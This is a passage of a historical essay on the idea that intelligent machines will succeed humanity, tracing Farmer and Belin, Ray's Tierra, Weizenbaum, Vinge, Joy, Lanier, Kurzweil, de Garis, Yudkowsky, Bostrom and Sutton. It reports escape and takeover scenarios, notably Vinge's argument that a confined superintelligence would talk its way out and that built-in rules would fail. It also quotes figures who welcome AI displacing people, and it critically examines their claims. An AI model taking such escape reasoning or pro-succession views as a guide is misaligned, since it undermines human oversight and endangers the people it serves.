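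The loop shows that reproduction needs only a pattern and a set of rules, not a special substance. But a loop that makes more loops doesn't develop into anything else. Farmer and Belin thought that any small change would destroy most such patterns, and that the tougher ones Langton had found couldn't evolve beyond a simple level. They said this was probably the central problem of the field.

### Farmer and Belin's successors

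*Artificial Life: The Coming Evolution* is the clearest statement about succession from inside the field. Farmer and Belin wrote it for a symposium in honour of the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, who had asked the speakers where their work would lead in fifty to a hundred years. They answered that a new class of organisms would probably emerge in that time, and that this would be the most significant event since the appearance of human beings. Counted from 1990, the range runs from 2040 to 2090, so it is too early to say the prediction was wrong.

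Farmer and Belin estimated that computers would match the power of the brain by about 2025. They assumed that the brain has ten billion neurons, each handling about 100 bits a second, and that computers would keep becoming about a thousand times faster every twenty years. If their estimate of the brain's power was wrong by a factor of 1,000, the date would shift by only twenty years. But they expected software to be the main obstacle, because the programs of the time broke at the smallest change and nobody knew how to write one that could improve itself as living things do. They thought this needed only "a few conceptual breakthroughs", though it is hard to know that in advance.

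Farmer and Belin called the outcome unavoidable, because machines that reproduce would be worth a lot of money. NASA had sponsored a study of a mine on the Moon that would dig up aluminium and use some of it to build more mines. The study group concluded that the mines would multiply by themselves after an initial 100 tonnes of equipment. Farmer and Belin also claimed that factories already made Macintosh computers with almost no human intervention. Rucker's visit to the chip factories four years later suggests that this was true in some places but not others.

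Once artificial organisms existed, they would evolve in a new way. Moravec had described learning as a faster kind of evolution, and Farmer and Belin traced its speed to inheritance. A giraffe that stretches its neck doesn't pass on a longer one, but people can teach their children what they have learned. An intelligent machine could pass on improvements to its body in the same way, by reading its blueprint, deciding what would be useful, and building the improvement into its offspring. Farmer and Belin compared this to a giraffe that sees the advantage of a longer neck and does the genetic engineering itself.

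They wrote that humans "may be the first species to create its own successor", and that our conscious descendants might one day consider humanity noteworthy mainly for what it gave rise to. If humans did this badly, the successors might be cold and malevolent. If they did it well, the successors might be "glorious, enlightened creatures" far beyond us in intelligence and wisdom. In the paper's abstract, they called the first outcome the ugliest disaster on Earth and the second humanity's most beautiful creation.

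They gave two reasons for not simply rejecting the idea. One was that no species has lasted for ever, and there is no reason to think ours will. Rucker made a similar point in his 1992 essay "Life and Artificial Life", writing that death is terrible for individuals but wonderful for the evolution of new kinds of life. He asked readers to picture an Earth on which nothing had died since the dinosaurs, with the animals piled hundreds of metres deep and no room for mammals to emerge. Both points are true, but they don't justify ending our species now, just as a person's mortality doesn't justify refusing them medical care.

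Their other reason was that shunning artificial life without deeper thought would show "a shallow anthropocentrism". We used to believe that we lived at the centre of the universe, and we had to give up that belief. But learning where the Earth is didn't settle how much its inhabitants matter, and people can object to being replaced without claiming to be at the centre of the universe.

Farmer and Belin worried most about war. They thought armies would find artificial life extremely useful, and that self-reproducing weapons might be impossible to recall even if everyone changed their minds. They hoped for treaties to suppress such weapons in advance, but pointed out how hard it had been to eliminate nuclear weapons. The machines that survived such a war might be even more hostile than the people who started it.

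Farmer and Belin wanted people to prevent this by giving artificial organisms good initial drives. But machines that can rewrite their blueprints can also rewrite their drives, just as Moravec's Exes would outgrow the laws people had built into them. Farmer and Belin partly admitted the problem when they wrote that humans would shape the machines "at the outset, at least." They also suggested that very high intelligence might lead to enlightened behaviour inconceivable to us. This suggestion has the same weakness as Hillis's hope for a wonderful successor that nobody can comprehend.

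To show what success would be like for humans, Farmer and Belin turned to *Childhood's End*, a novel by Arthur C. Clarke in which the world's children become telepathic and join into a single mind. In their summary, the parents are proud of what their children will accomplish and sad that they can't take part. They left out the ending, in which humanity dies out and the children destroy the Earth as they leave. If that is the good outcome, Farmer and Belin's word for it, "bittersweet", is too mild.

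They admitted that they had been intentionally provocative and that their vision might be inaccurate. With that caveat, the paper confidently forecasts succession and conditionally endorses it. They wanted people to steer succession but didn't ask anyone to speed it up.

### Tierra

Tierra, which the evolutionary biologist Thomas Ray wrote at about the same time, came closer than any other program to solving their central problem. Ray was frustrated that natural evolution is so slow and wanted to watch evolution happen in a computer. In *Narratives of Artificial Life*, the literary scholar Katherine Hayles describes how Tierra worked, drawing partly on conversations with Ray at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico.

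Ray's first difficulty was the fragility that had worried Farmer and Belin. A random change to an ordinary program almost always breaks it, partly because such programs find their instructions by numbered locations. Ray's creatures instead looked for patterns that matched in the way the two halves of a DNA molecule do. A creature that reached the pattern 1001 would search the nearby memory for its opposite, 0110, to find the instructions it needed. If a mutation changed the pattern, the creature would search for a different one. This was usually fatal, but sometimes the creature found a usable piece of code, perhaps in a neighbour, and a new species began.

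Ray started with a single creature 80 bytes long, which he called the ancestor. It measured itself, reserved that much memory, and copied itself there. The system flipped a random bit once every 10,000 instructions and occasionally made mistakes in copying. When the memory filled up, a routine called the reaper deleted the oldest creatures and those that had made the most errors. A creature that copied itself more efficiently could delay its deletion.

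Ray left the program running overnight, expecting a variation of one or two bytes at best. In the morning he found an ecology. Some of the new creatures were parasites, which had lost their own copying instructions and borrowed those of their neighbours. Later runs produced creatures that exploited the parasites. When a parasite tried to use such a creature's copying instructions, it copied that creature instead of itself, using its own share of the computer's time. Ray had not planned the parasites, as Hillis had in his experiments.

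This was a real discovery about evolution, because it showed that competition alone can produce strategies the programmer never thought of. But the creatures were a long way from a successor species. Ray himself had written the ancestor's ability to reproduce, so Tierra didn't show how reproduction could begin. The creatures also got better only at copying themselves. The smallest creature of the first night was 22 bytes long, about a quarter of the ancestor's length, because a shorter program takes less time to copy. Creatures gained nothing from understanding their world, which was very simple.

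Ray's creatures changed only by accident, unlike the machines Farmer and Belin imagined, which would read their own blueprints and improve them deliberately. The creatures also couldn't escape and reproduce outside the simulated computer that Ray had built for them, because an ordinary computer would process their code as data, not as instructions.

Hayles observes that the program output only bar graphs showing how many creatures of each length existed at a given time. People worked out the rest by reading the code, and told the results as a story of ancestors, invasions and revenge. She doesn't accuse Ray of deceiving anyone, since he had designed the system to behave like living things and the biological names described what he was trying to do. But the story makes it easy to forget how little is there, because a reader who hears that a parasite has invaded its host pictures an animal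 with a purpose. That reader may then naturally ask when such animals will take over.

Rucker wrote in 1992 that after the dreams of science fiction it was discouraging to look at real robots, which couldn't cope with unfamiliar surroundings. Although he had invented the boppers, he expected machines that people operate from a distance to matter more than independent robots, because people "want amplifications of themselves more than they want servants." That is a forecast of something like a merger between people and machines.

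### At the Santa Fe Institute

People in the field still took their creations seriously. Ray wrote that the object was to put "the natural form and process of life" into an artificial medium, so in his view only the medium was artificial. At a conference in 1994 he presented two proposals as complementary. He wanted to protect the rain forests of Costa Rica, and to release Tierra on the Internet as what he called a reserve for digital biodiversity. Tierra would run in the background on computers all over the world, mostly at night while their owners slept. Ray evidently wanted to add new kinds of life to the world, and he was also trying to save the existing ones.

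The anthropologist Stefan Helmreich did fieldwork among researchers at the Santa Fe Institute in the 1990s. In *Silicon Second Nature* (1998), he described people who regarded their programs as literally alive and compared themselves to gods when they set a simulated world running. They may well have meant it, but feeling like the god of a small world that you can switch off at any time is different from hoping that its inhabitants will replace you.

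## Critics and converts, 1976 to 2014

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, worked among people who hoped intelligent machines would succeed humanity, and he came to find that hope repellent. In 1966 he published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning what people typed into questions. Some users confided in it even though they knew how it worked, and some psychiatrists talked about treating patients with such programs. Both reactions alarmed him. In 1976, the year Hans Moravec wrote his first essay on intelligent machines, Weizenbaum published *Computer Power and Human Reason*.

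According to *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a University of St Andrews lecture slide about the book of the same name, he objected to certain uses of AI and to the "imperialism of instrumental reason", the habit of treating every question as a search for the best means to an end. He didn't argue that intelligent machines were impossible. One of his examples was a group of scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam. They didn't think a moral objection was enough, so they suggested the widespread use of landmines instead.

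### What computers ought not to do

Advocates of machine succession usually argued that machines should be in charge because they would do everything better than people. Weizenbaum thought greater ability settled very little about who should be in charge. John McCarthy, who gave AI its name, had claimed that a judge knows nothing we can't tell a computer. Weizenbaum replied that a computer ought not to judge people even if it could. He thought that judging someone, or treating their despair, takes an understanding that people get from having bodies, growing up in families and expecting to die. Because a computer would have a different history, he believed its intelligence would always be alien to human concerns.

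Moravec claimed that robots would be our children. A good objection is that children inherit a way of life by living it with their parents, whereas a machine could store every book about childhood without having had one.

Benjamin Kuipers and John McCarthy argued with Weizenbaum in print about his book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*. Kuipers thought it raised some important concerns but obscured them with "harsh and sometimes shrill accusations" against AI researchers. McCarthy called it moralistic and incoherent. They had some reason to complain, because Weizenbaum never gave a clear test for which jobs need a human. Someone who can't get a human therapist might reasonably prefer a program to nothing. Weizenbaum's argument gives people a reason to keep certain decisions for themselves, but it doesn't show that a world of contented machines would be worthless, because an alien intelligence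 isn't necessarily a bad one.

Weizenbaum was harsher about Moravec and Marvin Minsky in later years. He was born in Germany in 1923, and Nicholas Carr records that his family left in 1936 to escape the Nazis. In a 1998 interview with Bernhard Pörksen, available in English as *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*, Weizenbaum said that AI researchers had believed from very early on that they could create something much better than a human being and closer to perfection. Pörksen remarked that this would make humans a link between the apes and a superior machine, and added that Luc Steels, an AI professor in Brussels, had proposed calling the new being *Homo cyber sapiens* or *Robot hominidus intelligens*. Weizenbaum said that Moravec's plan to transfer human consciousness to a robot pointed in the same direction.

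Weizenbaum also objected to Minsky's description of the brain as a "meat machine". He pointed out that Minsky had chosen "meat", which people eat or throw away, over "flesh", which is alive. Minsky probably meant only that brains obey the laws of physics, and it is unfair to infer contempt for humanity from one joke. But Minsky later proposed replacing the whole body part by part, so Weizenbaum was right about how little Minsky was attached to it.

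### Vernor Vinge and the end of the human era

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, was not a critic of AI. At a NASA symposium in March 1993, he predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that "the human era will be ended" shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, so the latest date he gave has not yet passed.

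Vinge compared the change to the appearance of humans. Other animals mostly adapt at the speed of natural selection, but people can try things out in their heads, which is thousands of times faster. He thought that minds able to do this much faster than ours would leave us about as far behind as we left the animals, and would also design their own successors. He called this event the Singularity. Such minds might emerge in single computers or in networks, he thought, or people might reach that level by linking their minds closely to computers or by improving their brains biologically.

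He acknowledged that it might never happen. At an August 1992 workshop held by Danny Hillis's company, most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the raw power of a brain in ten to forty years. But a minority suspected that single neurons do far more than generally believed, in which case computers might be ten billion times too weak.

Unlike Arthur C. Clarke, Vinge quoted I. J. Good's condition that the ultraintelligent machine be docile, but he rejected it, writing that such a machine would not be humanity's tool any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, had argued that people could use superhuman machines safely by confining them or building rules into them. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. One day for the masters would be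 about 2,700 years for the prisoner, who would surely find some "helpful advice" that led to an escape. He argued that strict rules would also fail, because they would make a machine less capable and competition would favour builders who left them out.

He thought the Post-Human era could be "pretty bad". Humans might die out, but he thought it might be scarier if larger minds used minds as intelligent as ours as components for routine jobs. Some of those components would be so single-minded that today we would put them in a mental hospital.

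Vinge had hoped that technology that makes people more intelligent would be a safer route. But a reader of his draft pointed out that it would create "a rather sinister elite", and Vinge admitted that a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one that evolved by fighting. The best he could ask for was that "humans themselves would become their own successors" and treat everyone else well. Even this worried him, because a mind that lived forever would have to keep growing, and he wondered what sympathy it would have for the person it had once been.

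His essay is therefore a forecast that also expresses a hope for merger. He said he would sometimes be more comfortable viewing these events from a distance of a thousand years instead of twenty, which suggests he wasn't looking forward to them. He thought they were unavoidable if they were possible at all. His one example of a ban on the technology came from the novel *Dune*, and he argued that any country that imposed one would only ensure that someone else got the technology first.

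### Bill Joy asks people to stop

Seven years later, Bill Joy argued in his essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (*Wired*, April 2000) that people should try to stop anyway. Joy had written an early version of the Unix operating system as a student and was a founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, one of the largest computer makers of the time. The journalist John Markoff (2000) noted that such warnings had usually come from social critics or scientists outside the mainstream.

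Joy had met Ray Kurzweil at a conference in 1998, and it troubled him that a serious inventor expected people to merge with robots. He then read Moravec's *Robot*, including the passage about species that meet superior competitors. He feared that superintelligent machines might compete with humans for resources, and had similar fears about genetic engineering and nanotechnology. All three technologies could produce things that copy themselves, so a single mistake or attack could spread. Building a nuclear weapon takes large facilities and rare materials, but Joy wrote that "knowledge alone" would be enough to use these technologies.

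Joy took his worries to Hillis, whom he had known for years, and asked him about Kurzweil's scenario. According to Joy, Hillis said that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them.

This is Joy's recollection of a private conversation, but it fits other things Hillis said at the time, such as his comparison of humanity to a caterpillar. The remark isn't very reassuring, because people get used to all sorts of bad things, and they can only get used to a change they survive. Samuel Butler saw in 1863 that gradual change could be the danger. Hillis was more polite about Joy in public. He told Markoff that very few technologists look at the whole picture, and that most who do are optimists.

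Joy proposed "relinquishment", or giving up research into technologies that are too dangerous, citing the United States' abandonment of biological weapons. Vinge thought such restraint couldn't happen. The American example counts against him, but the Soviet Union's conduct supports him, since it signed a treaty against such weapons and secretly went on making them. Giving up robots would also mean giving up profits, which was not true of biological weapons. Joy himself told Markoff he doubted that anyone could restrain commercial development. Asked whether a technological species could survive, he said yes, "but not without additional care".

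Nathan Myhrvold, the chief technology officer of Microsoft, replied that people had always made apocalyptic predictions about technology because change frightens them. He was right about the history, but the earlier predictions were mostly about other machines. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid gave a better answer in chapter 11 of *The Invisible Future*. They compared Joy to Einstein and Oppenheimer, who were not enemies of technology, but thought he had overlooked how society responds to dangerous inventions. People react with laws, protests and changes of habit, which alter what gets built. This is true of technologies that arrive slowly enough for people to react, but whether the ones Joy feared would do so was in dispute.

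Joy's essay got a great deal of attention. Sid Karin (2000), who directed a national partnership of supercomputing centres, wrote that Joy had repeated his warnings at several forums and on CNN. Joy accepted the forecast he had heard from Kurzweil and Moravec, and objected only to the outcome. Jaron Lanier objected to the outcome and also attacked the forecast.

### Jaron Lanier against the cybernetic totalists

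Lanier was a musician and a pioneer of virtual reality, and many of the people he criticised were his friends. In November 2000, his *One Half a Manifesto* (Lanier, 2000) gave the name "cybernetic totalism" to a set of beliefs that he thought most of his colleagues shared. They believed that patterns of information are the best way to understand reality, that people are nothing more than such patterns, and that subjective experience is unreal or unimportant. They also thought Darwin had explained all creativity, and that software would improve as fast as hardware. He argued that these beliefs led them to conclude that computers would soon become the masters of matter and life, perhaps around 2020.

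Lanier called this conclusion an eschatology, a doctrine about the end of the world, and historians have since made similar comparisons with religion. But most of his objections were practical. Chips kept getting faster while programs stayed unreliable, and he predicted that a race of superintelligent robots about to consume humanity would probably suffer a Windows crash. His new laptop was much faster than the one he had used ten years earlier, but it took all night to index his files instead of an hour, because he had more files and because doubling the size of a problem often more than doubles the work.

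He also didn't expect evolution to write the software. He thought evolution was very good at optimising but bad at strategy, since it had made excellent feet and fins but never a wheeled animal. He added that the parts of a system that change fast can't change very much, as when germs adapt quickly to a new drug but take a very long time to evolve into owls.

Later software has undermined this argument. The programs that now hold conversations and write code learned from examples instead of being written rule by rule, and they improved a good deal as they got more computing power. Lanier's other objections don't depend on how good software gets.

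Lanier doubted that people could reliably recognise a better species. Hillis had suggested that people have more of some hard-to-define quality than single cells do, and that something might one day have more of it than people. Lanier answered that this wouldn't be obvious, because people would be the judges, and they would judge the new beings about as reliably as they judge the characters of pet dogs. Alan Turing had proposed that a machine should count as intelligent if a human judge can't tell it from a person. Lanier pointed out that a machine could also pass because the person had become less intelligent. He thought this was already happening when people borrowed money they didn't need, just to improve the credit ratings that software calculated for them.

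Another objection was about responsibility. Lanier wrote that treating technology as autonomous is "the ultimate self-fulfilling prophecy", because people who believe that machines are bound to take over will stop making the decisions that might prevent it. Moravec treated technology as autonomous when he claimed that progress is "inflicted on people". Lanier himself feared that the richest people would buy near-immortality and become a separate species.

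Lanier admitted that his refusal to count computers among the things that deserve our empathy was partly a matter of faith. Advocates of machine minds could fairly ask why he should have faith in neurons, but their first replies were mostly ruder. The philosopher Daniel Dennett told him to "grow up and do some real criticism". Du Pasquier (2002) repeated the remark with approval in *Re*, a post to a mailing list. An editor's note in Foresight Institute's *Jaron Lanier Takes On "Cybernetic Totalists"* summed up the manifesto as "I am right and virtuous, and you are all evil and deluded". The editor complained that Lanier seemed to think anyone who looked forward to a posthuman future must hate humanity. The complaint was fair, because many such people expected to be part of that future.

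### Kurzweil's answer, that humans will merge with machines

In *One Half of an Argument* (2001), Kurzweil replied to Lanier that the machines would not be outsiders. He wrote that our destiny is in our hands and expected Lanier to agree, but he counted technology as part of "our hands" because he saw humans and machines as belonging to one civilisation. He used the word "singularity" for the time when nonbiological intelligence, though derived from purely biological intelligence, dominates it, and he expected this by 2040 or 2050. In his books he described people getting there by putting more and more computing machinery into their own brains.

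Kurzweil also answered Lanier's practical objections, accusing him of "engineer's pessimism", by which he meant focusing too closely on current difficulties to see the trend. In 1985, biochemists who had just spent a year reading one ten-thousandth of the human genome thought finishing it in fifteen years was absurd. Speech-recognition software with a vocabulary of 1,000 words cost $5,000 that year, but by 2001 software with a vocabulary of 100,000 words cost $50. He argued that engineers could copy the brain's methods region by region instead of inventing intelligence from nothing. He thought evolution had been leading towards greater intelligence, beauty and love, and called this a spiritual direction.

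As it turned out, the most capable programs learned mainly from text and owed little to detailed models of brain regions. But Kurzweil was right that self-organising methods such as neural networks would avoid the fragility of ordinary software.

His merger is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose a person's mind is half brain and half machine, and the machine half doubles every year while the brain stays the same. Kurzweil gave roughly that pace for the growth in computing power a dollar buys. After ten years the brain is less than a thousandth of the mind, and after twenty, about a millionth. The resulting mind may remember being human, but Vinge's question about its sympathy for the original person applies here too. Moravec had conceded that uploaded humans who kept up with the competition would end up as AIs. People who refused the machinery, or couldn't afford it, would live among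 far more powerful beings. Kurzweil answered Lanier's worry about the rich by saying that such technologies quickly become almost free, which helps people who join late but not those who never want to join.

### Hugo de Garis's divided loyalty

Hugo de Garis wanted to build machines that would succeed humanity, and he said plainly that they might kill everyone. He ran a group at Utah State University that designed "artificial brains". In a draft of his book *The Artilect War*, de Garis (2001) used the name "artilect" (from "artificial intellect") for a machine of godlike intelligence, trillions of trillions of times above the human level.

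He got these numbers by extending the trend in computer chips. He calculated that if the parts of a chip kept shrinking until 2020, each atom could store one bit, so an object the size of an apple could store about a trillion trillion bits. Quantum computers would then multiply that total enormously. Memory chips had come nowhere near one bit per atom by 2020, and quantum computers give large speed-ups only for certain kinds of problem. Storing more bits also isn't the same as being more intelligent, and there is no scale on which something could be a trillion times smarter than a person. But his argument depends only on machines being much cleverer than we are.

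De Garis expected people to notice the danger at home. Household robots would improve every few years, like personal computers, until their owners began to ask how clever the robots could get. Neither the United States nor China would want to stop first, because each would fear the other's robot soldiers. People would then divide into two camps:

- Cosmists would want to build artilects. They would regard doing so as the destiny of the human species and almost as a religion, and to stop at "the puny human level" would be a "cosmic tragedy".
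- Terrans would want to prevent it, because artilects might decide that humans are a pest. The only way to be certain that this never happens is never to build them.

He thought the two sides would end up at war, and that with late twenty-first-century weapons the war would kill billions.

De Garis answered the suggestion that artilects would respect us as their parents by saying that nobody could be sure of it. People swat mosquitoes without stopping to admire them, although a mosquito is more intricate than anything twentieth-century engineers could build. Our survival might be a matter of "supreme indifference" to an artilect. Moravec had used the idea of parenthood to comfort people. De Garis wanted much the same machines but wouldn't promise that they would treat us as parents.

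He described himself as "schizophrenic" on the subject. He called building artificial brains "a magnificent goal for humanity to pursue", and the thought of godlike creatures filled him with a religious awe that kept him working, but he was also "terrified" of what might follow. He wrote that he probably wouldn't live to see it, so a private hope of escaping death doesn't explain his enthusiasm.

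De Garis endorsed machine succession and made it an aim, and he was unusually honest about the danger to people. His awe gave him a reason to want artilects, but it doesn't give everyone else a reason to accept the risk. If people never build artilects, none will exist to be disappointed. The Cosmists, who want to build them, would have to show that the universe would be enough worse without them to justify risking the lives of people who never agreed to it. The Terrans, who oppose building them, have an easier case to make, and they don't need to insist on zero risk.

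### Eliezer Yudkowsky changes his mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, was 17 when he wrote *Staring into the Singularity* (1996). He took the idea from Vinge but did not share Vinge's unease. He was furious that about 150,000 people died every day, and he thought a superintelligence could end that and every other problem. He wrote that people's only responsibility was to build something smarter than themselves, and that whatever came afterwards was not theirs to solve. If he had to choose between humanity's survival and the superintelligence, he put the superintelligence first. In 2000 he helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to build one as soon as possible.

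So Yudkowsky had machine succession as an aim, if that was what the superintelligence decided on. In 2008 he published a series of blog posts about how he had come to believe this, including *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* and *That Tiny Note of Discord*. By 1997, he recalled, he had worked out an argument that he considered close to a proof:

1. Nobody knows whether life has any meaning, that is, whether any outcome is really better than another.
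2. If it has none, every choice is worth the same, so this possibility can't affect which choice is best.
3. We can therefore act as though life has a meaning, even without knowing what it is.
4. People have failed to find out what it is, so they need a superintelligence to do it for them.
5. The superintelligence will then do whatever is right. Anyone who says it would wipe out humanity must mean either that this is the right thing to do, or that nothing is right, in which case building it can't be wrong.

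The second step is ordinary decision theory. If *p* is the chance that life has a meaning, the expected value of an action is *p* times its value in that case, plus (1 − *p*) times zero. The second term is always zero, so it doesn't affect comparisons between actions.

The mistake is in the last step. Yudkowsky said he had treated "right" as meaning "what an argument could compel any sufficiently intelligent mind to accept". He later concluded that no argument can do this, because a mind acts on a reason only if something in it responds to reasons of that kind. A superintelligence could understand human morality perfectly and have no interest in following it. His original argument had overlooked the possibility that a machine would kill everyone even if doing so was wrong.

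In 2000 it occurred to Yudkowsky that even if life had no meaning, some people might still prefer that an AI not kill them. Although his own premises implied that nobody's preferences would matter in that case, he began to design a backup plan for it. Planning what the AI should do if it found no ultimate purpose made him think about how anyone puts a goal into a machine. In 2001 he published *Creating Friendly AI*, about building an AI that would stay benevolent towards humans. Over the next few years he stopped believing that intelligence alone would make an AI benevolent, and realised that his first plan could have destroyed the world if it had succeeded. His institute later turned from building AI quickly to studying how to make it safe.

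Yudkowsky's early essays confirm his later account of what he used to think, though he wrote that account years afterwards, when he had a new position to defend, and may have made the story tidier than it was. The error he describes is real, and others made it less openly. J. Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin, for example, had suggested that very high intelligence might lead to enlightened behaviour, which needs the same missing step. The objection doesn't apply to Warren McCulloch, who didn't assume that clever machines would be good and only asked whether they would have more fun.

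### Nick Bostrom's uninhabited society

In 2012, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized Yudkowsky's conclusion in his orthogonality thesis, which states that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he also developed an objection to machine succession that applies even if the machines never attack anyone and are extremely successful.

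George Eliot's narrator had imagined machines carrying on everything people do with no consciousness to enjoy it. Bostrom explained how a civilisation might reach that state from a better starting point, an argument he had first made in 2004. In his scenario, digital minds begin as complete persons, perhaps uploaded humans, and have to compete for work. An employer who wants the accounts done needs only the parts of a mind that are good at accounting. As firms became able to copy, trim and recombine minds, those that assembled the most efficient parts would beat those that employed whole minds with a taste for music and jokes. If consciousness turned out to be unnecessary for the work, it could disappear too, without anyone deciding to get rid of it.

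What remained, which Bostrom called "a Disneyland without children", could be richer and more intricate than anything on Earth today. But it would contain no being whose welfare mattered, so nobody would benefit from its wealth.

Bostrom didn't claim that this would happen. Consciousness may come with any intelligence of the right kind, in which case competition couldn't remove it. It survived natural selection in animals, which suggests it was useful to them or hard to avoid, though that might not hold for minds built in other ways. But anyone who endorses replacement has to assume the successors will have experiences. Moravec had judged whether machines have experiences by their behaviour, which a machine without experience could imitate.

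Kurzweil had accepted the main point in his reply to Lanier. He wrote that a world with no conscious being to experience it "may as well not exist", and that no device could definitively detect consciousness unless its makers had built philosophical assumptions into it. If he was right about both, people could hand the future to machines that described their joys in detail, with no reliable way to check whether the machines felt anything.

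## Open advocacy returns, 2013 to 2026

### Larry Page and Elon Musk

In July 2015 Elon Musk, who ran SpaceX and Tesla, argued about AI with Larry Page, a co-founder of Google and then its chief executive, at Musk's 44th birthday party in the Napa Valley. According to *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times report by Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), Page thought that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that one day many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win. Musk said that the machines would destroy humanity. Page finally called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future.

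The word, usually spelled "speciesist", comes from arguments about animals, where it describes someone who gives a creature's interests less weight just because it belongs to another species. It doesn't fit Musk's objection very well, because someone who gave humans and machines equal weight could still object to either wiping out the other.

Some of the more than thirty guests at the party gathered to listen. Metz and colleagues interviewed two people who were there, but they don't say which details came from those interviews. The MIT physicist Max Tegmark also described the argument in his book *Life 3.0*. According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, he recalled Page arguing that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology*, an essay attacking such views, presents a longer version of the sentence as Page's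 own words, but the wording is Tegmark's.

Walter Isaacson, Musk's biographer, dates the quarrel to a birthday party in 2013. Business Insider reported both that date and 2015, along with the reply Isaacson attributes to Musk, "Well, yes, I am pro-human". In Isaacson's account, which Fortune (2023) summarises, Musk quarrelled with Page and then urged Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the London AI company DeepMind, not to sell the company to Page. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, so if the quarrel happened in 2015, Musk had already failed to prevent the sale and was a few months away from helping to found OpenAI. The two men had been friends for more than a decade, so they may have had the same argument twice.

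Musk himself dated it to 2015 when he testified on 28 April 2026 in his lawsuit against OpenAI. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk told the jury OpenAI exists because Page called him a specieist. That account suited his case that OpenAI had betrayed a mission to benefit humanity. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that Musk had lost a power struggle there and was suing out of "sour grapes".

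The accounts agree on who argued, what about, and the insult, but are much less clear about what Page wanted. Metz and colleagues report that he predicted a merger followed by a competition. Tegmark writes that Page called digital life desirable and expected a good outcome if people let digital minds be free. If Tegmark's summary is fair, Page endorsed a digital future, but the summary doesn't cover what would happen to people who stayed biological. No account by Page himself has turned up, and the man he was arguing with has done the most to publicise his opinion.

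Musk has since made a similar forecast. Truthdig quotes him as saying that humanity increasingly looks like "a biological bootloader for digital superintelligence". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main software. He also expects almost all intelligence to be digital, with biological intelligence as a backup in case the machines prove brittle.

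### Richard Sutton's four steps

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, has publicly argued for succession. He is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, and he won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. In a 2023 talk on AI succession, which Truthdig quotes, he said that AIs "could displace us from existence" and that people should "embrace and prepare for" succession rather than resist it.

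He set out his reasoning in a 2025 interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel:

1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

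Sutton concluded that succession to AI or to AI-augmented humans is inevitable. Someone who expects humans to merge with AI, rather than be replaced by it, could therefore accept his whole conclusion. Patel said he agreed with all four steps of Sutton's argument.

The second and third steps have no deadline, so they are fairly safe claims as long as people keep trying. The first explains why they would. Hans Moravec and Vernor Vinge had made much the same point about rival countries. But governments can agree to ban one thing while disagreeing about most others, as they did when they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. A ban on superintelligence would be harder to keep because superintelligence would be much more tempting than those chemicals, but this shows at most that succession is likely.

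The fourth step is the weakest. Humans came to dominate other animals in large part because they were more intelligent, but among humans the cleverest people are mostly not in charge. Power also depends on what someone wants, who will obey them, and who had power before. A very large gap in intelligence might outweigh these factors, as the gap between humans and chimpanzees did. Even so, a superintelligent machine that didn't want power wouldn't need to take any. Sutton could reply that somebody else would build one that did, but the fourth step would then be only as strong as the first.

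### From inevitable to welcome

Sutton separated his forecast of succession from the question of how to feel about it. He told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly, and encouraged people to "think positively about it." He had been less careful in a lecture in Singapore that June. According to the host university's report, *Experience beats knowledge* (NUS, 2025), he called AI "the inevitable next step in the development of the universe" and predicted that it would be an "unalloyed good".

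Something inevitable isn't necessarily good, even if trying to prevent it is pointless. Everyone dies, and we still pay doctors to postpone death and make it less painful. If succession is certain but could be good or bad, people have a strong reason to try to make it good. So Sutton needs further reasons for welcoming it, and he gave Patel several.

One argument for succession was that people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and building an intelligent machine would mean they had succeeded. That would be a triumph, but we could understand intelligence without putting the machine in charge.

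He also asked Patel to take the point of view of the universe, in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed beings. He called animals and plants replicators because they copy themselves without understanding how the copies work, just as parents can produce an intelligent child without knowing how intelligence works. We would understand a designed mind, he said, so we could change it deliberately, and it could go on to design others.

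Sutton's own research makes this contrast doubtful. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports that he wants an agent whose mind starts with nothing specific to the world and forms its own concepts from experience. He thinks its core might take only five pages of code. Danny Hillis couldn't explain even the sorting program he had bred, and the mind that grew out of Sutton's code could be as hard to understand as a child's, though people would understand the code itself.

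Sutton next appealed to kinship, saying we can choose to see AIs as our offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified. Patel answered that the Nazis were human too, and nobody would be happy to hand them the future for that reason. Thinking of the machines as family would not change what they do.

Sutton replied that most people already have little influence over governments or atom bombs. He thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad", which makes him more open to change. Patel pointed out that the Bolshevik Revolution was also a change, and that even a Russian sick of the tsar would have been wise to ask what would follow. Even people with little influence have some protection, because their rulers need them to work and fight. Machines that could do both would remove that protection.

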